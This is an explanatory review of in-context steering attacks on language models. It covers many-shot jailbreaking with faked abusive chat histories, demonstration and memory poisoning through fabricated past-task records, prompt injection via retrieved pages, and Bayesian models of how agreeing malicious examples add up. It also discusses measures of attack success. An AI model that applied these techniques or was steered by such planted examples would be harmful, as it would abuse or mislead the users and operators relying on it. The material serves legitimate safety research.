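# Do Malicious Examples in a Prompt Work Better When They Agree with One Another?

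## Examples in the prompt and what it means for them to agree

A large language model produces text by repeatedly estimating what comes next after the text it already has. The text it starts with is the prompt, which often contains worked examples. If a prompt contains four English sentences with their French translations, then a fifth sentence in English alone, the model will usually supply the French. This ability is called in-context learning. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe it as learning new patterns from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. They say its mechanisms are still largely unknown.

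An attacker can exploit the same ability by putting examples of bad behaviour in a prompt, which can lead the model to produce more of it. An attempt to change a model's behaviour this way is an in-context steering attack. Whether such examples work better when they agree with one another is hard to settle, because examples can agree in several ways and most methods of making them agree less also weaken them for reasons unrelated to agreement.

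Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, write the prompt for such an attack as a sequence x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x. Each demonstration, or "shot", pairs a request xᵢ with its response yᵢ. The last item, x, is the target query, and the model's answer to it shows the effect of the demonstrations.

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues took 568 innocent questions written by people, on subjects such as Cantonese opera and buying a guitar, and had a model without harmlessness training answer each one with an insult. A prompt might contain ten of these exchanges, followed by a question about train times. The attack works if the assistant insults the user instead of helping. Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, did so more than half the time after about eight examples. Because the questions are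 harmless, any harm in the prompt is in the replies.

### Where an attacker can place examples

The most direct way to put malicious examples in a prompt is to fake the chat history. By default, a chat model's programming interface (API) may keep no record of the conversation, so the calling program sends the whole transcript with every request. Anthropic tells developers in *Using the Messages API* that they can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. Ordinary programs have good reasons to do this, but it also lets an attacker invent hundreds of turns in which the assistant was abusive. Models newer than Claude 4.5 return an error when the caller writes the opening of the final reply, but this restriction doesn't apply to earlier turns. The attacker needs API access because, as Anil and colleagues point out, consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai don't let users insert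 an invented dialogue. In this attack, the attacker is also the user and chooses the number of examples, their order and their wording.

An outsider can also attack somebody else's assistant in other ways. Some applications store a pool of examples and select a few for each query, a setup that *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) formalizes. Corrupting those examples is called demonstration poisoning. It works only if the attacker can write to the pool and the selection method then picks the planted examples. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) gives the alternatives of intercepting the user's input or controlling the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Few outsiders can do either.

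An attacker needs less access to plant examples in a retrieved document. The attacker only has to write a web page, email or shared file that the assistant will read, or control the text returned by one outside tool that it calls. Placing attacker text in such material is called prompt injection. But the planted exchange then appears inside a document rather than as the assistant's own earlier turns, so the model may treat it as information about a rude assistant and stay polite.

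Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, often have a long-term memory. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), the system updates its memory from the record of each session when that session ends, and retrieves from it before the next one. An attacker who alters a single tool result can therefore influence later sessions without access to the system prompt, the user's requests or the memory software. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, also assume an outsider with no privileged access. In their account, the attack requires that the agent write to memory, that what it writes be the attacker's content, and that a later task retrieve that content.

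One of their attack classes, false precedent insertion, is very close to planting a demonstration. The attacker fabricates a record of a past task, laid out like the agent's own records, that gives the approach taken and a successful outcome. In the running example, this would be a note that the assistant once insulted a complaining customer and the customer went away satisfied. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes planting such false successes through ordinary documentation. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that memory poisoning also works on products in public use. In a manual check on live web interfaces, the attack planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases on both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the testers had drawn these cases from attacks that had already succeeded elsewhere. The attacker gives up control over the form of the examples, because memory systems extract, merge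 and summarise, and ten carefully matched examples may come back as one sentence.

### Five senses of agreement

Suppose an attacker has placed ten examples in the prompt. They may all show the same behaviour whatever their subjects, with the assistant being abusive whether the subject is opera or guitars. Wei and colleagues built their attack on this principle, collecting demonstrations from many kinds of task and keeping only the level of safety constant.

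Agreement on a rule is a different requirement. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, treat clean demonstrations as unanimous evidence for one rule r\*, so that yᵢ = r\*(xᵢ) for every pair. They create a conflict by replacing one response with the output of a different rule, r′. Ten insulting replies can lack a common rule if some go on to answer the question and others refuse, and nothing in the questions explains the difference. A single rule can also cover ten replies that differ in behaviour, for example if the assistant insults everyone who writes in lower case and is polite to everyone else.

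Jiao and colleagues also distinguish conflict among examples from conflict between the examples and what the model already knows. The insult prompt involves only something like the second kind, because its examples agree perfectly with each other but go against the politeness the assistant learned in training.

Examples agree in topic if they share a subject, and in format if they share a layout, a typical length or a set phrase. A model can copy the format without copying the behaviour. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, began every demonstrated response with "Answer:" and then gave several models harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B used the same opening in 86.9% of its refusals, while Gemma-4-31B almost never used it when refusing.

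In the fifth sense, examples agree when they are statements that support the same claim. Several web pages might each report that users of this service have asked for rude replies. None of the pages demonstrates a rude reply, but they corroborate one another. Dash and colleagues describe a version in which an attacker spreads paraphrases of one claim across several sources, and an agent compressing its history treats the repetition as a sign of importance.

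The sets below show how far these senses can come apart.

| Set of examples | Behaviour | Rule | Topic | Format | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting replies on ten subjects, all laid out as chat turns | Same | Same | Different | Same | None |
| Questions about opera, with polite and insulting replies at random | Mixed | No single rule | Same | Same | None |
| Ten subjects, with insults for lower-case questions and politeness for the rest | Mixed | Same | Different | Same | None |
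| Insults about opera, half in chats and half in emails; some also answer the question, with no pattern | Same | No single rule | Same | Different | None |
| A news page, a forum post and a manual, all reporting that users want rudeness | Not shown | Not shown | Same | Different | Supporting |

Which of these columns matters depends on what a model extracts from its examples, and that varies between models. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models a test that separates copying a nearby demonstration from combining information across the prompt. About a third preferred the copied answer, a few showed no clear preference, and the rest preferred the answer that fitted the rule. For a model that copies, agreement among ten examples might do little more than ensure that the nearest one is an insult.

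### Amount and agreement

The question is whether the model gives the attacker's response more often when the examples in the prompt agree more with one another in one of the five senses. The two sets of examples being compared differ only in that agreement, and match in number, length, position and the harmfulness of each example.

The matching matters because position alone can have a large effect. Dai and Patel found that, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless demonstrations, moving the harmful ones from the start of the prompt to the end raised compliance with harmful requests by about 35 percentage points on Gemma-4-31B, 19 on Llama-3.1-8B and 13 on OLMo-3.1-32B. They also cut every demonstration to 2,000 characters to limit differences in length.

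Agreement of behaviour is especially hard to isolate. Replacing five of the ten insults with polite replies makes the set agree less, but it also halves the number of insults, and either change could reduce the model's rudeness. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that attacks succeed more often as the share of harmful demonstrations rises, on every model in the study. This does not show that agreement helps, because for a given total, a higher share of harmful examples also means more of them.

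A better design keeps the ten insults and adds ten polite replies. The number of harmful examples then stays at ten, while the harmful fraction, their share of all the examples, falls from 1 to 0.5. Dai and Patel used this design with 8, 16 and 32 harmful demonstrations, and by default they put the harmless ones first so that the harmful ones stayed next to the target query. The effect is called dilution if the added examples lower the attack's success and amplification if they raise it.

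Even this does not isolate the effect of agreement, because the prompt has doubled in length and the polite replies are themselves evidence for politeness. If each example separately makes insults or politeness more likely, the polite ones will offset some of the insults without agreement having any effect of its own. Harmless examples also do not always disagree with harmful ones. In Dai and Patel's experiments, both kinds of demonstration show an assistant doing what the user asked, so they agree on compliance and differ on whether the request was harmful.

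A cleaner test would keep every example harmful and vary only what the examples have in common. It could compare ten insults with ten replies that are each bad in a different way, such as one insulting and one dishonest. But if the experimenter counts insults in the responses to the target query, the first set also resembles the outcome more closely, and it could have a larger effect for that reason alone. Topic raises the same problem, since ten examples about opera will be close to a target query about opera and far from one about trains.

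### Two measures and their weaknesses

Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of target queries on which the model gives the response the attacker wanted. The rate is easy to understand and requires only the model's outputs, but a person or a program has to judge each one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an observed rate is only an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the choice of requests, the conditions of the attack and the definition of success. Comparing two rates is meaningful only if the underlying quantities are comparable and the measurement of each is valid.

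An attack's measured success can depend heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran an attack like Wei and colleagues', with twenty demonstrations, on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. It succeeded on 40% of 50 harmful requests when the judge was a search for refusal phrases, 4% when it was a trained classifier, and 44% when it was a language model applying written criteria. Without the attack, the rates for the same requests were 30%, 4% and 24%, so the demonstrations added 10 points, nothing or 20 points, depending on the judge.

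Wei and colleagues had reported 87% on Vicuna-7B with only ten demonstrations. Token limits may explain part of the gap. Wei and colleagues could fit at most fifteen of their demonstrations into a window of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), whereas Nguyen and colleagues set a limit of 2,048 tokens for twenty, so some of the twenty may never have reached the model. The number of attempts also matters, because a request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in ninety tries.

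A success rate also registers very little near zero. Suppose better-matched examples raise the probability of an insult from one in a million to one in ten thousand. On 500 target queries the experimenter will most likely count no insults either way. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the likelihood of a harmful response. They took a harmful answer a to the target query q and computed the negative log-likelihood

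−log P(a | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q),

averaged over many prompts, where a lower value means a more probable answer. If the one-in-a-million probability belongs to a particular insulting reply, the same improvement moves this measure from 13.8 to 9.2 and is plain to see.

The likelihood measure has its own drawbacks. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which Anil and colleagues lacked for Google DeepMind's models, so they left those models out. It also scores particular wordings, so it may barely detect that a model has become ruder if the model uses different words. In one of their training runs, even benign answers became less likely, which they attributed to the model's phrasing drifting away from that of the test answers.

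This dependence on wording is a serious problem for comparisons of agreement. Anil and colleagues drew most of their test answers from the same source as the demonstrations. Ten insults in one style make an eleventh in that style more probable, partly because the model has picked up the style. An experimenter who compared them with ten insults in mixed styles could mistake a gain from shared style for a stronger disposition to insult.

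## How agreeing examples add up: the Bayesian account

In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, the examples in a prompt are evidence about what kind of conversation the model is in. The account is named after Bayes' rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis as evidence comes in. Suppose a model has learned from its training data that some conversations involve a polite assistant and others an abusive one. Each example changes the probability of each kind, and the model's next reply depends on those probabilities. On this account, the effects of examples add up when they agree and cancel out when they conflict.

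### Hidden concepts and mixed behaviours

According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues were the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They assume that a hidden concept shapes each training document. The concept of a short biography, for instance, tends to produce a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was", the biography concept fits and the model supplies "Polish".

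Such a prompt is also unnatural, since real biographies seldom jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that a model that fits its training data perfectly can still infer the right concept as examples accumulate. Their proof covers artificial text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which generate words by moving between unseen states. It adds up how much less likely the examples are under each wrong concept than under the right one. If the difference per example is larger than the error introduced by the unnatural jumps, the wrong concept's probability shrinks towards zero. The theorem assumes that every example comes from one shared concept, so it shows what agreeing examples can do but doesn't cover examples that conflict.

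Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to misbehaviour. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = λP₋ + (1 − λ)P₊

Here λ is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. They proved that if λ is above zero and the components differ enough, some prompt will make the whole model behave like the bad one. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

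(1/β)(log 1/λ + log 1/ε + log 4)

β is a lower bound on the average evidence that a sentence from the bad component carries, and ε is how far the resulting behaviour may fall short of the bad component's. With log 1/λ = 20, β = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 2.6 sentences. Because the formula uses the logarithm of λ, making the bad component a thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence.

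Wolf and colleagues also showed that the attacker's text must grow in proportion to any well-behaved text at the start of the prompt. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, they estimated that about three sentences of bad behaviour would make the model misbehave, close to what they observed. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. But nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for P₋.

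They also estimated that each bad sentence provided about five times as much evidence in the chat model as in the version without alignment training. Alignment training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer while making each example of it stronger evidence.

### From examples to log-odds

The argument is easiest to follow with two modes, h for an abusive assistant and s for a polite one. Let C be a prompt with examples d₁, …, dₖ. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the abusive mode after the prompt:

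P(h | C) = λP(C | h) / [λP(C | h) + (1 − λ)P(C | s)]

The same rule for the polite mode has the same denominator, so dividing one equation by the other removes it:

P(h | C) / P(s | C) = [λ / (1 − λ)] × [P(C | h) / P(C | s)]

The left side is the odds of the abusive mode. The probability of the whole prompt under a mode is the product of the probabilities of its examples, each given the ones before it. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

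log-odds after the prompt = log [λ / (1 − λ)] + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ

where eᵢ = log [P(dᵢ | earlier examples, h) / P(dᵢ | earlier examples, s)].

The first term is the prior log-odds, which is strongly negative in a model with good safety training. Each eᵢ is the evidence from one example. If an abusive assistant is 2.1 times as likely as a polite one to produce a given exchange, that exchange contributes about 0.75 (all logarithms here are natural). A polite exchange contributes a negative number. A total of L corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴸ), an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid.

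Take a model with prior log-odds of −6, and suppose that every insult adds 0.75 and every polite reply subtracts 0.75.

| Examples in the prompt | Total evidence | Log-odds | Probability of the abusive mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −6 | 0.25% |
| 16 insults | +12 | +6 | 99.75% |
| 12 insults | +9 | +3 | 95.3% |
| 12 insults and 4 polite replies | +6 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 insults | +6 | 0 | 50% |
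| 8 insults and 8 polite replies | 0 | −6 | 0.25% |

Turning four of the sixteen insults into polite replies cuts the probability from 99.75% to 50%, and turning eight returns it to its starting value. The consistent set has a larger effect because none of its evidence cancels. The sum has no separate term for agreement, so twelve insults with four polite replies have exactly the same effect as eight insults alone, even though the eight agree perfectly and the sixteen don't.

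The size of the effect also depends on the starting log-odds. With 32 insults the log-odds are +18. Replacing four of the insults with polite replies lowers the log-odds to +12, but the probability stays above 99.99%. An experimenter using the same model and the same kinds of example could therefore find that a few dissenting examples have a large effect or almost none, depending on the total number of examples.

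Agreement can have an effect of its own in two ways. First, eᵢ depends on the earlier examples. A second insult about opera may add little evidence to the first, in which case agreement on topic would weaken the set. Second, the effect of agreement depends on which modes the model has. Suppose the prompt mixes insults with lies. If the model has separate modes for an insulting assistant and a lying one, each lie may be evidence against the insulting mode. If it also has a mode for an assistant that is bad in every way, the insults and the lies are both evidence for that mode. Whether two kinds of bad behaviour agree therefore depends on what the model learned in training, and an experimenter cannot determine it from the prompt.

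### A test on personas

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compared the log-odds form with the behaviour of real models. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, one set per persona, each question asking whether the model would say a given statement. The personas represent psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona answers "yes" to half the statements and "no" to the other half, so a model can't match it by repeating one word. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 answered questions and measured the probability it assigned to the persona's answer to a new one.

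They combined this with activation steering, in which a researcher changes a model's internal state directly while it processes a prompt. To find the change that corresponds to a persona, they took the average internal state for the persona's answers and subtracted the average for the opposite answers. They then added this difference, multiplied by a chosen strength m, to the model's internal state. If the Bayesian form holds, steering should act like a change in the prior and move the log-odds by the same amount whatever the examples. Their formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

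log-odds = b + a·m + g·Nᵖ

N is the number of examples, b is the prior log-odds, and a, g and p are constants, with p below 1. The probability of the persona's answer followed a sigmoid in Nᵖ, and steering towards the persona shifted the curve so that the model needed fewer examples. Across the five personas, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour on held-out data at 0.98 on average. The formula also predicted the number of examples at which the persona's answer became the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. It fit Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples, similarly well overall.

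A correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on new steering strengths but on the same personas they had fitted it to. They also fitted four adjustable numbers to averages over many prompts, and individual prompts were less regular. When the steering was very strong, the formula failed and the answers drifted towards 50%. The finding that the effects of steering and examples add is still informative, because a formula in which they interacted could easily have fitted better.

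The exponent p makes the total evidence differ from a plain sum. Sixteen equally informative, independent examples should carry sixteen times the evidence of one, but with p = 0.5 they would carry only four times as much. Each further agreeing example therefore adds less than the one before. This form doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. Bigelow and colleagues chose it to match the power law that Anil and colleagues had reported for many-shot jailbreaking.

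Their derivation allows for disagreement. If M of the N answers go against the persona, the evidence is proportional to (N − 2M) divided by a power of N. Four opposing answers among sixteen would halve the evidence, as in the worked example. But every example in their experiments matched the persona, so M was always zero and this prediction remains untested. Testing it would require sets that mix matching and opposing answers, such as those Jiao and colleagues built.

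### Count, share and breadth on seven models

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, did vary the mix. They apply the two-mode sum to jailbreaks of models that accept both images and text, with a harmful mode and a safe one. Either mode may produce a harmful answer, but the harmful mode does so more often. The success rate is therefore

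pₛ + (pₕ − pₛ) × P(h | C)

where pₛ and pₕ are the rates of harmful answers in the safe and harmful modes. They also add a correction for redundancy, which gives

log-odds = L₀ + Σαᵢ − Σβⱼ − Σγᵢⱼ

L₀ is the prior log-odds, αᵢ is the evidence from a harmful example, βⱼ is the counter-evidence from a benign one, and γᵢⱼ is the overlap between two harmful examples. The overlap is larger when both concern the same category of harm, so two examples about fraud should add less evidence than one about fraud and one about malware. In this version, examples help an attacker most when they agree in behaviour but differ in topic.

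The experiments covered four Qwen3-VL models, Kimi-VL-A3B, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The default prompt had eight harmful examples from four categories. Zhang and colleagues also applied adversarial perturbations, small changes designed to get past a model's safeguards, to both the examples and the target query. Even the runs without examples were therefore attacks, and GPT-5.4 gave a harmful answer in 10.8% of those that used text.

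With text attacks, success rose on every model in each of three tests:

| What changed | Range | GPT-5.4 | Gain across the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of harmful examples | 0 to 12 | 10.8% to 46.9% | 31 to 40 points |
| Harmful share of eight examples | 25% to 100% | 12.2% to 35.7% | 24 to 30 points |
| Categories among eight harmful examples | 1 to 8 | 26.2% to 41.9% | 13 to 17 points |

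Attacks using images, with or without text, produced the same pattern. When Zhang and colleagues spread the examples over several turns of a conversation, the overall trends remained, with a few local reversals.

The success rate rises less regularly with the number of examples than a plain sum implies, since equally strong examples would each add the same amount to the log-odds. On GPT-5.4, the success rates for 0, 4, 8 and 12 examples were 10.8%, 29.2%, 35.7% and 46.9%. If one treats these rates as the probability of the harmful mode, the first four examples add 1.2 to the log-odds, the next four add 0.3 and the last four add 0.5. The early examples seem to count for much more, as they do in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, but that formula doesn't explain why the last four add more than the middle four.

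Of the three results, the one on categories is the most interesting for agreement, because the number of harmful examples stays at eight. All eight show the same disposition, and they work better when their subjects differ. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to lower redundancy, but a wider range of categories is also more likely to include the target query's. If the target queries were spread evenly over the benchmark's 13 prohibited scenarios, a single category would match the query about 8% of the time, and one of eight categories would match it about 62% of the time. The attack could then improve because one example closely resembles the query, even if redundancy had no effect.

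The size of the gains gives the redundancy term little support on GPT-5.4. Suppose that only pairs from the same category overlap, and that they all overlap equally. Eight examples from one category contain 28 such pairs. Dividing the examples evenly among two, four and eight categories leaves 12, 4 and 0 pairs. Each doubling of the number of categories should therefore bring half the improvement of the one before. The three measured gains were about 0.25, 0.20 and 0.26 in log-odds. A more flexible pattern of overlaps could fit these numbers, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure the overlap between any two examples.

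### How much of the share effect is amount

Raising the harmful share from 50% to 100% replaced four benign examples with four harmful ones, so agreement and the number of harmful examples rose together. Zhang and colleagues do not separate the two effects, but they also tested prompts with four harmful examples and no benign ones. Comparing the two sets of results roughly separates the effects. The figures below are success rates for text attacks.

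| Model | 4 harmful and 4 benign | 4 harmful | 8 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48.0% | 52.0% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 43.8% | 46.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.5% | 43.5% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 33.9% | 40.6% | 49.3% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 35.5% | 43.5% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.6% | 29.2% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.1% | 37.6% | 40.1% |

On average, success rises by 13 points from the first column to the last. Removing the benign examples accounts for about 5 of those points, and adding four more harmful examples accounts for about 8. Much of the apparent effect of the proportion of harmful examples therefore comes from their number. The split varies widely between models. On GPT-5.4, nearly all of the gain came from the extra harmful examples, while on Gemini 3.5 Flash, about three-quarters came from removing the benign ones.

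Even the 5 points may not be due to agreement, because the benign examples also lengthened the prompt and may have pushed some of the harmful ones further from the target query. The content of the benign examples matters too, since refusals would directly contradict the harmful examples, whereas helpful answers would agree with them in complying with the user, as in Dai and Patel's experiments. The appendix doesn't say which kind Zhang and colleagues used in this test. Either could count as benign in the theory, which defines a benign example as any exchange that the safe mode is more likely to produce than the harmful mode. That could be a refusal of a harmful request or a helpful answer to an ordinary question.

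The reported standard deviations are little help in judging the smaller gaps. Zhang and colleagues give one for each result over five runs, but many are identical to two decimal places across different conditions, which would seldom happen with separate sets of runs. For GPT-5.4, the standard deviation is 1.31 both for four harmful examples alone and for four harmful with four benign, and 2.13 both for no examples and for two harmful with six benign.

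At the lowest share, two harmful examples with six benign ones, success was close to the rate with no examples. It was slightly lower on four of the seven models and slightly higher on the other three. Six benign examples therefore roughly cancelled two harmful ones in the sum, so each benign example carried about a third as much weight. The worked example assumes equal weights only for convenience. An attacker facing models like these could include a good deal of harmless material before losing the whole effect.

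### Fitted terms and other curves

The account would be better supported if researchers could measure the evidence in each example and then check that the total predicts the model's behaviour. So far they have mostly chosen the values that make the formula fit. Zhang and colleagues fitted one logistic formula to part of their results and used it to predict the rest. Its predictions were off by about 3 percentage points on average, which is a good result for settings not used in the fitting.

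But the fitted formula differs from the derived one. It adds separate terms for the number of harmful examples, their share, the strength of the perturbations and the number of categories. It contains no term for the number of benign examples or the overlap between pairs. Its accuracy shows that success changes smoothly with these four quantities, but not that the model weighs individual examples as the theory requires.

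Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B by clustering its internal states as it responded to different prompts. Two clusters scored better than one, three or four on a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalises complexity. This supports dividing the model's states into two broad kinds. But two clusters would also appear if the model simply had different internal states when refusing and when complying, whatever process led it to refuse or comply.

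Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared a Bayesian curve directly with rival curves. For two competing tasks, their law amounts to

log-odds = log (ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + K·n·log (P⁺/P⁻)

The ratio ρ⁺/ρ⁻ is the prior odds of the demonstrated task, n is the number of examples, and P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of an example under the two tasks. K allows for a model learning more or less from each example than the simple theory assumes. The derivation treats all the examples as identical, so the law assumes perfect agreement.

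On small models trained from scratch on artificial text, the law was the best of four at predicting a whole curve from its first 5%. Its average error was 0.049, against 0.062 for the next best, a power law. On seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, however, the four laws fitted about equally well, with average errors between 0.160 and 0.168. Arora and colleagues conclude only that real models' behavior is compatible with Bayesian learning.

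The two curve-fitting studies also differ on how evidence accumulates. The log-odds rise in direct proportion to the number of examples in Arora and colleagues' law, but by less with each added example in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. Both groups report good fits, and both used persona questionnaires from the same collection. If two different rules can each describe the data well, a good fit is only weak evidence about which rule the models follow.

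Arora and colleagues' most useful result for safety, which depends less on the exact curve, comes from comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions. That training lowered the prior probability of harmful answers, but with enough examples the harmful task dominated in both versions. On a Bayesian reading, the training left the evidence in each example largely intact. Wolf and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that alignment training also makes each bad example stronger evidence. The two groups used different models and estimated the evidence by different methods, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

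### Do models update as Bayes' rule requires?

The theorem of Xie and colleagues applies to an idealised predictor. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that it doesn't establish that models perform Bayesian inference on arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. The paper accepts that a trained model can come close to the exact Bayesian answer in controlled tasks. It cites experiments that compared the outputs of small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with answers worked out mathematically.

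Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test that needs no fitted curve. For example, a model sees the results of 50 coin flips and gives a probability of heads for the next one. It then generates several more flips itself and gives a probability for the one after those. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so on average they should leave the probability unchanged. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and any Bayesian learner must have it when the order of the data doesn't matter.

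Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. After 50 observed flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 flips. Most models also failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed with short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

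This rules out exact Bayesian updating in the models they tested, all of which are now old. It is weaker evidence against the rough claim that agreeing examples add up, because the test measures how a model reacts to data it generated itself, whereas an attacker supplies all the examples. Falck and colleagues also acknowledge that a small error at each step can build up over 100 steps, so a model could fail on long runs and still weigh sixteen supplied examples roughly as the sum describes.

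How much evidence an example provides also depends on the model that reads it. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports how far models shifted as they saw up to sixteen pieces of evidence on whether a scientific claim was supported. The evidence multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about 2.7 for Qwen3 without its reasoning mode and by about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. In log-odds, these are shifts of about 1.0 and 0.3, a threefold difference. The models were making factual judgements, not responding to jailbreaks, but the results show that an attacker can't calculate in advance a single strength for a set of examples that holds for every model.

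The order of examples is a more serious problem for the simple sum. If each example provides independent evidence about the mode, the total is the same in any order. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested models on simulated trials in which they received evidence over three rounds. Their judgements were close to Bayesian overall. But when weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction fell sharply, and instructions to follow Bayes' rule did not remove the effect. Dai and Patel also found that order matters, with harmful examples working better at the end of a prompt than at the start.

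A more elaborate Bayesian model could account for this by giving recent examples more weight. That would be reasonable, since an assistant that was polite and has become abusive is likely to stay abusive for the next turn. But such a model needs another rule for how quickly older examples lose their influence, and two prompts with the same mix of examples could then have very different effects if the order differed.

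## Many-shot jailbreaking: one behaviour shown across many topics

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant behaving badly, so that the model continues in the same way. Anil and colleagues introduced the attack in 2024. During 2023, the longest prompt a model could accept grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million, which made room for hundreds of examples rather than a handful. Because those examples can show one behaviour across many topics, the attack is a good test of whether agreement in behaviour is enough to make the examples work when their topics differ.

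The results of that test are in dispute. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that harmless or even meaningless text could get past a model's safeguards as effectively as harmful examples. If that were true in general, agreement among the examples would hardly matter.

### From a few examples to hundreds

Besides the insults, Anil and colleagues used questionnaires on malevolent personality traits and a set of openly harmful requests. For the requests, a model without harmlessness training wrote questions in four categories and answered them in full. The researchers shuffled these exchanges, laid them out as a dialogue and put a new harmful question at the end. They made shorter prompts by removing examples from longer ones and keeping the same final questions. The table gives the share of Claude 2.0's answers that were harmful.

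| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues summarize their results by saying that the attack fails with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. The failure at 5 fits the harmful requests, but "consistently" better describes the other two tasks. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than 90% of the time after 256 examples. On the psychopathy questionnaire, five models from 2023 (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) gave the malevolent answer nearly every time after about 128 examples.

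### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood of a harmful response followed a power law on every task:

average of −log P(harmful response) = C·n⁻ᵅ + K

Here n is the number of examples, and K is the value that the measure approaches as n grows. If K is zero, the logarithm of the measure is log C − α·log n, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The intercept, log C, is the height of the line at one example. The slope, −α, shows how quickly the model picks up the behaviour from further examples.

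If C is 10, α is 0.5 and K is zero, the measure is 10 with one example, 2.5 with 16 and 0.625 with 256. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 0.005%, 8% and 54%. If a developer doubles C, which raises the intercept, the attacker needs 1,024 examples instead of 256 to get back to 54%. If the developer instead halves α, which flattens the slope, the attacker needs 65,536. An attacker can therefore overcome a higher intercept by adding more examples, but a flatter slope could make the attack impractical. In the paper's experiments, further safety training raised the intercept but left the slope largely unchanged.

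The same kind of curve described how the underlying model learned from examples on six ordinary question-answering datasets. This suggests that the attack works through the same mechanism as harmless in-context learning, although similar curves can have different causes. The curves were steeper for larger models in the Claude 2.0 family, so those models needed fewer examples.

A falling negative log-likelihood doesn't guarantee a successful attack, since part of the fall can come from a shared style. Kim and colleagues found that it fell steadily on Llama-3.1-8B while the success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range.

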